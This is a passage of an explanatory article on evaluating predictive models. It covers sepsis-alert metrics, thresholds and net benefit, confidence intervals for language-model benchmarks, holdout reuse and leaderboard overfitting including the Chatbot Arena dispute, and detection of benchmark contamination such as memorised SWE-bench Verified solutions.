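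A hypothetical patient develops sepsis on her third day. Her score passes 25 on the first day, drops, and passes 25 again four hours before onset. In the count per patient, she contributes one true alert and no false ones, because the tester looks only at the eight hours before onset. In the count per prediction, the high scores on her first day are false alerts, since no sepsis followed within eight hours. A nurse on the ward would have seen those alerts too, and could not have discarded them as the tester did, because that requires knowing when sepsis will begin.

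Length of stay also matters. If a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance each hour of a stray high score, the chance of at least one is 5% in a five-hour visit and 63% in a 100-hour stay. At Tufts, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis typically stayed almost a week. The short visits left little time for false alerts, and this raised the per-patient AUROC.

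Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off, so that staff get fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely above chance. They think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, mute the alerts that would have come closer to onset. For example, an alert nine hours before onset is too early to count as correct, and it mutes any others until one hour before onset.

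Tuttle and colleagues regard the count per patient as too favourable to the model, but they caution that neither count settles how good the model is. The count per prediction depends on the tester's choice of window and horizon, and its results are harder to interpret clinically. Other studies also report much higher figures per prediction. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour one. Both tested locally trained versions, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Tufts result per patient is in line with theirs. Averaging separate AUROCs for each hour may have lowered the Tufts figure per prediction, since this method compares only patients who have been in hospital equally long.

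Counting per patient can also make a model look worse. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, trained a different model on American data and applied it to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Counting every hourly prediction gave an AUROC of 0.67, and using each patient's highest score gave about the same. When they shortened the records of patients without sepsis to make observation times similar in both groups, the AUROC per patient rose by 0.08. Before this correction, patients without sepsis had more chances of a stray high score because their records were longer, whereas the record of a patient with sepsis ends at onset. This is the reverse of the situation at Tufts.

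Do and colleagues prefer to count every prediction, because doctors in intensive care monitor patients continuously. Sensitivity does not measure how often the alarm would sound. At a threshold that caught 80% of cases, their model sounded 0.55 alarms per hour for patients without sepsis, or more than one every two hours. With a four-hour mute, the rate fell to 0.14 per hour.

### The Tufts results by age

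The overall results at Tufts do not show the large differences between age groups. These figures are based on one result per patient, again with an alert threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |
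| All | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62.0% | 87.6% | 14.5% |

More than half of all sepsis cases occurred in patients over 69, for whom the AUROC was only 0.75. Almost a third of the older patients without sepsis triggered an alert. They made up about a quarter of all stays but accounted for roughly 60% of the false alerts. Among patients under 34, the model missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases.

The overall AUROC is high partly because it includes comparisons between groups. Ranking an 80-year-old with sepsis above a healthy 25-year-old is easy, and a hospital with many young patients has many such pairs. A doctor on a geriatric ward has to choose among older patients, so the 0.75 is the relevant figure there.

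The table also shows that low prevalence doesn't always mean low PPV. Sepsis was rarest in the youngest group, but that group had the highest PPV because so few young patients without sepsis reached a score of 25. The same threshold is in effect stricter for younger patients than for older ones. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each age group, but it would then have to explain why two patients with the same score receive different treatment.

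### Four measures and their questions

Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same scores with four kinds of measure. Their results for Sepsis-3, with one score per visit, were:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a patient with sepsis get a higher score than one without? | 0.89 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | How high is the PPV, averaged over all levels of sensitivity? | 0.24 |
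| Calibration error | How far are the predicted risks from the observed ones? | 0.05 |
| Net benefit | Do the true alerts outweigh the false ones at a given relative cost? | Positive only at low risk thresholds |

A precision-recall curve plots the PPV (precision) at each threshold against the sensitivity (recall). If a model ranks patients at random, the PPV equals the prevalence at every threshold, so if 3% of patients have sepsis, the area under the curve is about 0.03. An area of 0.24 is therefore much better than chance, even though it looks poor beside an AUROC of 0.89.

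#### Precision-recall curves and rare outcomes

Researchers disagree about which of the two areas to prefer when the outcome is rare. Those who favor the area under the precision-recall curve argue that the AUROC barely changes even when false alerts increase enough to overwhelm a hospital's staff. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patients have sepsis and a model catches 60 of them. If its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, that point on the ROC curve moves by one hundredth of the plot's width. But the number of false alerts doubles from 99 to 198, and the PPV falls from 38% to 23%.

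The argument against it is that precision depends on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients had sepsis, the same model, with a false-positive rate of 2%, would have a precision of 77%. Do and colleagues chose the AUROC as their main measure because prevalence differed between their two datasets and changed with the prediction horizon. They could not have told whether a change in precision came from the model or from prevalence.

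The Boston results show how much the two can differ. Dutta and colleagues scored the model against three official definitions of sepsis, using the same patients and predictions. Two of these are SEP-1, which is used for hospital quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public health surveillance.

| Definition | Prevalence | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Area divided by prevalence |
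|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

SEP-1 has the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 has the largest area under the precision-recall curve. Do and colleagues divide this area by the prevalence to make such results easier to compare. The last column does the same, and its ranking matches the AUROC ranking. The correction is rough because the ratio can be higher when the outcome is rarer.

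The AUROC depends on the mix of patients, although a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. It was 0.92 among people sent home from the emergency departments and 0.75 among those admitted from there. The area under the precision-recall curve was lower for those sent home (0.07) than for those admitted (0.26). Most of the people sent home were plainly not septic, so the model could easily rank them below the few who were. People sent home made up 68% of all visits and helped raise the overall AUROC to 0.89. A hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

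The AUROC is better for comparing how well models rank the same kinds of patients at different prevalences, and the area under the precision-recall curve is better for estimating the workload at one hospital. Both average over thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends looking at pairs of precision and recall at several thresholds when judging a model for a particular use.

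#### Calibration

Neither area depends on calibration. The scores of Epic's model can't be taken as probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and found a calibration error of 0.05, and they call the model's calibration relatively poor. If this error is the usual average gap between predicted and observed risk, it is five percentage points, whereas the average risk was only 2.9%. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had an error of 0.029. Calibration errors for rare outcomes therefore need to be compared with the average risk. Patel and colleagues could not assess calibration for the older models in their review because most of the studies did not report it.

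### How a threshold weighs the two errors

Suppose a patient has a probability p of developing sepsis. Let M be the harm of missing a case and F the harm of a false alert. Staying silent has an expected harm of pM, and giving an alert has an expected harm of (1 − p)F. An alert is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p/(1 − p) > F/M

The risk threshold t is the value of p at which the two sides are equal, so t/(1 − t) = F/M. A hospital that issues alerts at a risk of 10% or more treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alert. With a threshold of 50% it treats them as equally bad, and with a threshold of 2% it treats a missed case as 49 times as bad. Any choice of threshold implies such a judgement, even if nobody at the hospital has considered it. The threshold has this meaning only if the scores are calibrated probabilities.

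Net benefit uses the same ratio to put both kinds of alert on one scale. With TP true alerts and FP false ones among n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Giving no alerts has a net benefit of zero. At Tufts, an alert score of 25 produced 650 true alerts and about 3,830 false ones in 31,951 stays. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alert, the net benefit is (650 − 3,830/9)/31,951, or 0.007. This is equivalent to finding seven cases per 1,000 stays without any false alerts. If a missed case is only four times as bad, the net benefit is about −0.01, and the hospital would do better without the alerts.

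The break-even point is the number of false alerts per true one. It is about six when counting by patient and 24 when counting by prediction, so the unit of counting can determine whether the same alerts seem worthwhile. These figures are averages over all alerts, and patients who only just reach the threshold usually have a lower risk than the others. Including them is justified only if a missed case outweighs even more false alerts than the average suggests.

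In Boston, the model's PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold. The model would therefore never be worth using for anyone who considers a false alert as bad as a missed case. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low risk thresholds, where false alerts are given much less weight than missed cases.

Some rules for choosing a threshold implicitly weigh missed cases against false alerts. A common one, Youden's, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is a share of the positive cases and specificity is a share of the negative ones, so when there are 33 patients without sepsis for each one with it, as in Boston, the rule gives a missed case 33 times the weight of a false alert. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where sepsis was more common, the ratio is nine. Prevalence sets these ratios, and they may not match how much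 worse doctors think a missed case is than a false alert. Dutta and colleagues report a threshold of this type, a score of 9, at which the model flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of the cases.

Single-number metrics also imply a relative weight for false alerts and missed cases. Accuracy weights them equally. So does the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases, so swapping the numbers of false alerts and missed cases doesn't change it. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 195 papers on language and image models and found that most of the commonly reported metrics were largely insensitive to the type of error. That may be acceptable for comparing learning methods in research, but a hospital or a stadium needs to know which type of error its model is making.

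Patel and colleagues want each hospital to set its threshold by the net benefit for its own use of the model, rather than by the vendor's general guidelines. Their example is another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will die within a year. At a threshold of 45, it had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among people with advanced cancer. Among people aged 65 or over in general, its sensitivity was 23% and its specificity 98%. A cancer clinic may accept many false alerts to discuss end-of-life care with most of the patients who need it, while a general practice might not.

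The stadium's vendor considered letting in one terrorist exactly as bad as turning away one innocent spectator. On that view, a gate with 50 false alerts and 4.5 true ones does more harm than good, and the 99.99% accuracy of a gate that flags nobody is the right figure to use. The gate becomes worthwhile if missing a wanted person is more than about 11 times as bad as stopping an innocent one. Most people would probably put the ratio far above 11 for a terrorist and perhaps below 11 for someone wanted over an unpaid fine, so the owners must say who is on the list to defend a threshold.

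## Chance variation and repeated use of one test set

The lender's model classified 870 of its 1,000 test loans correctly. With the same metric, threshold and labels, it might have classified 860 or 885 correctly in another sample of 1,000 loans from the same population.

The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that is right on a share p of n independent test cases, it is

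SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 80% on 1,000 cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this formula to tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, hypothetical set of similar questions. The score then estimates the model's skill on that larger set, and the interval shows how far the random choice of questions may have shifted the score. He recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

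### Small test sets

Many recent tests have few questions because only experts can write them, which makes each one expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual 95% interval is unreliable for such tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. In their simulations with 100 questions, the interval contained the known true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

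They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, gives almost the same result. The choice of method hardly matters with thousands of questions, but a large test often consists of many small tasks, and the choice still matters for the score on one of those.

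### Groups, pairs and repeated runs

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail in French too, just as ten recordings of one person carry less information than recordings of ten people. The clustered standard error allows for this:

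SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all pairs of different questions from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get a whole group right or a whole group wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's tests of Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so those questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. With few groups, even the clustered interval is too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable.

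Two models should answer the same questions so that some of the luck cancels out. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 83% on the same 1,000 questions. If an analyst has only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.19²) = 1.74 points, and the interval for B's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. Now suppose the analyst also knows that both models are right on 780 questions and both wrong on 150, while A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 50. Only those last 70 questions separate the models. The standard error of the paired difference is √((0.07 − 0.03²)/1,000), or 0.83 points, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points, which excludes zero and so supports the conclusion that B is better.

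Counting wins across several tests can mislead for similar reasons. In a made-up example from Miller, one model wins by 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions, then loses by 3.1 points on a test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on MGSM. Only the win is hard to explain by chance, even though the model looks weaker when wins are counted.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The variance of its score then has two parts:

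variance = (V + W/K)/n

V is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, W is the average variance of its results on a single question, and K is the number of times it answers each one. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The developer has to average the results for each question before calculating the confidence interval, because treating 1,000 questions with four answers each as 4,000 separate cases would make the interval too narrow.

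Miller advises against reducing the model's randomness just to get steadier scores. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to one, the model would average 67% normally, but 75% if it always gave its most likely answer. The 75% would overstate the accuracy for users who leave the randomness on.

Whether V belongs in the error depends on the performance claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. The usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of questions is not a matter of chance. Two models can therefore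 differ significantly on the test without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model on the results of 22 language models. In its simplest form, such a model gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to ability minus difficulty. Estimating these together gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy if the model's assumptions hold. The model also separates V from W. According to NIST, the systems averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about small tables and a set about logical fallacies, but their answers to the same question varied more on the fallacy set. Repeated runs would therefore help more on that set.

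When a developer trains and tests a model on a small dataset, the measured quality also depends on which records happen to land in the training and test sets. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, randomly split each of seven education datasets 100 times and compared a linear model with always predicting the average. The linear model did better in every split of a dataset with 32,593 records from online courses. On a dataset of 186 lecture segments, it did better in 80 splits, and its error varied between splits by more than twice its average advantage. A developer who tried several splits could have reported only the most favorable result.

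### The best of a hundred models

Suppose a developer has 100 models that are each right on exactly 80% of the target population, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model will score about 80% + 2.5 × 1.26 = 83.2%. Its 95% interval, from 80.9% to 85.5%, does not include the true figure. On new cases, the model would score about 80%.

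The excess would be about 1.9 points with ten models and 4.1 with 1,000. It is smaller if the models make the same mistakes, as models of similar design often do.

None of the 1,000 cases entered the training data, but the developer used their labels to choose a model, as training does. Reuse can do more damage when each attempt builds on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which participants submit answers and see only their score. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each case. The kept sets match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions on 1,000 cases, the best single submission would score about 55% and the vote about 71%, but both would score about 50%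 on new cases.

A careful developer can make the same mistake without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases with random labels and 10,000 meaningless features. They chose features that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those with a matching correlation in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting model scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

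### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed to put a program between the developer and the held-out data. For each model that the developer submits, the program takes these steps:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as four points, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
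4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the developer can't fit a model to individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy, however the developer picks the models. The number of models tested can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided that few of the models overfit the training data.

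For 100 models, fewer than ten of which overfit, the formula in the proof requires about 14 million cases to achieve a tolerance of ten points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in the proof for direct use. In the experiment with random labels, they chose much looser settings. The program still prevented overfitting to the held-out data, but the accuracy it reported was off by up to four points.

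### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for competitions such as those on the website Kaggle. Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the hidden labels for a public ranking during the contest, and on the rest for the final ranking. The Ladder changes how the organiser updates the public score:

1. The organiser scores each new submission on the public part.
2. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, say one point, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
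3. Otherwise, the organiser shows the previous best again.

If the published score rises in steps of one point, it can rise only about 100 times, so participants learn very little about the labels from most submissions. The guarantee covers only the best submission so far. Whatever strategy the participant follows, the published score will, with high probability, differ from that submission's true accuracy by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases. Under Kaggle's usual method, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

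The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With the constant left out, 100 submissions on 1,000 cases give a bound of about 23 points. Participants can also weaken the protection by using several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also made a practical version with no fixed step, in which a new submission has to beat the old one by at least one standard error of their paired difference. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking barely changed. The method therefore did participants little harm, but the contest also had little overfitting to prevent.

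### ImageNet and Kaggle in hindsight

By the late 2010s, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, and many suspected that the progress was partly an illusion. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and improvements on the old test sets carried over in full to the new ones. If the newer models' lead had come from reuse of the old test sets, it should have shrunk on the new ones.

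Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) replied that much of the ImageNet drop came from how Recht's team had selected images. The team had asked several people whether each image matched its label, and picked new images with the same rates of agreement as the old ones. Because so few people judged each image, these rates were partly luck. The new candidates were harder on average, so a new image with a high rate was often a hard one whose rate was high by chance, which made the new test set harder than the old one. Choosing the best of 100 models by a noisy score has the same effect. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

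Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason, which is that developers who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous one are in effect following the Ladder.

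### The Chatbot Arena dispute

These studies give less comfort when a company can test many models and hide all the scores but one. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous models into scores. For models with scores R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that users prefer A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means 52%.

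Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and published the score of only one. They counted 27 such versions between January and March 2025 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company with its own models in the Arena.

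Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect of testing more versions but reported conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

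Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that the best of 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company.

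The overlap between the two copies' intervals does not answer the criticism, because identical models' scores differ only by chance, and a company that publishes the higher one benefits from that chance. But Arena has the better case on the size of the effect. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points. The best score among 27 identical models would then be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, which gives roughly 14 points for the best of 50, close to Arena's figure. A much larger gain would require versions that differ in how much users like them.

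Arena regards finding the best version as a benefit of testing, but the version that wins votes may not be the one that a company releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental model that Meta had customized to appeal to voters. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena defended itself by saying that it published only the released model's score. Willison objected that companies could still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished.

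Testing also gives companies data they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

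The rules have since changed. In May 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, announced that it would mark a score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, apply the mark, now "preliminary", to every model that a company tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many versions the company tested, until the model has "enough fresh votes". A company that wants its score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

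Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck from the published score, but readers can't find out whether a model was the only one its maker tested or the best of 27.

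## Test questions a language model has seen or recognises

The lender could hold out 1,000 loans because it had a complete list of its loans and chose which ones the model would learn from. Developers train language models on text from much of the web, and nobody has read it all. If a test is online, its questions will probably end up in the training data unless the developer finds and removes them. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a language model's training data or in what it can look up during the test.

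*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that removing the original files is not enough to keep a test out of the training data, because people quickly copy new tests into other repositories, forums and datasets. Even a test with restricted access can get in indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on the output of another that has already learned the questions.

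### Copies, paraphrases and searches

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of test material in the training data. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. One of the tests it covers is CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the test's images out of the training data, but a search of the text showed that most of the question-answer pairs were still there.

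Paraphrases and translations of test questions are harder to find in training data than exact copies, but they can still help a model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which training on altered or partly masked test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

A model that can search the web may also find the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in programs that search, read web pages and then answer. They mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. It opened a page containing both the question and the right answer for 507 of 2,089 questions in MedMCQA, an older set, and for 23 of 2,450 in the newer MedXpertQA.

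Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.5% on most of the 507 questions. When the program's search results included sites that host tests but it found neither the question nor the answer, it was right 84.4% of the time. If it would have been right equally often on the 507 questions without finding the answers, finding them raised its overall score by about three percentage points.

Their headline figure, an inflation of up to 4%, is less certain. It appears to be the gap between the program's score on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on the 77 of them for which no suspicious site turned up (20.8%). With only 77 questions, the second score has a standard error of 4.6 points. On MedMCQA, the program scored higher on the questions with no suspicious site than on the full set, probably because it searches longer on hard questions and so finds more of these sites.

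Testers can block known sources of answers. When Anthropic gives its models web access for Humanity's Last Exam, it blocks sites known to discuss the exam. Another model then reads the record of each attempt, and Anthropic marks an answer as wrong if the tested model got it from such a site.

### How to detect contamination

A developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies with little computation, but paraphrases share few such runs with the test and translations share none. Outsiders usually can't do this search because most companies do not release their training data.

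Outsiders can sometimes look at probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can calculate how predictable it finds a whole question. For a text of T words, the usual measure is the average

(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the t-th word. If the model finds the original wording much more predictable than a paraphrase that reads just as naturally, it has probably trained on the original. However, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which this signal was weak for modern models, and *Beyond the Black Box* notes that later training on human feedback can erase it.

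#### Twins of old questions

A more direct method is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems matched the old ones in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

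The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, the participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. Models with larger drops also tended to assign the old problems a higher probability. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the drop. The most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved over half of the new problems.

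A model whose score does not drop may still have been trained on the test questions. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had removed the test questions for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

Anthropic used the same method on CharXiv, rewriting 100 items so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items. Contamination therefore does not seem to have raised their scores much, although most of the questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. A sample of 100 could miss an effect of a few points. Anthropic's training data also contained many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with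 pictures. Anthropic could not write equivalent versions of most of those questions, so it left MMMU-Pro out of the system card.

#### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training data was collected. The 2026 US mathematical olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic had finished collecting training data for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 97.6%, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%.

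Contamination can't explain that gap, but the olympiad has only six problems. Anthropic ran each one ten times, which reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers but not in the organisers' choice of problems. The answers are proofs, so three language models marked them, two of them Anthropic's own, and the lowest mark counted. A new problem can also resemble an old one, and these six will soon be in the training data of later models.

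#### Taking the tools away

When a test requires web search, testers can turn search off to estimate how many answers the model has memorised. BrowseComp, for example, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search and other tools, and 24.0% when Anthropic removed the tools and the model's step-by-step reasoning. In some of the longer answers without tools, the model still worked out the problem from general knowledge. Of the short answers, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on how much the model had memorised.

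*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the main methods for detecting contamination and concludes that no method detects every type. It advises auditors to record, among other things, what they searched for, what access they had, and how much time passed between the test's release and the model's training data cutoff.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before the programmers fixed it. It must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Some of these tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

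Some SWE-bench task descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. It then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review. Developers soon began to report scores on it routinely when they released new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and memorised solutions as the two reasons.

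#### Faulty tests

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
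| Tests demand a detail that the description does not mention | 35.5% | The fix must contain a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix with any other name fails |
| Tests check for more than the description asks | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed these and solved all the others would score 83.6%.

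#### Memorised solutions

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew about the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI looked for more such cases by having GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 rounds. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task's description and produced the exact condition that the programmers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and solution from its identification number alone.

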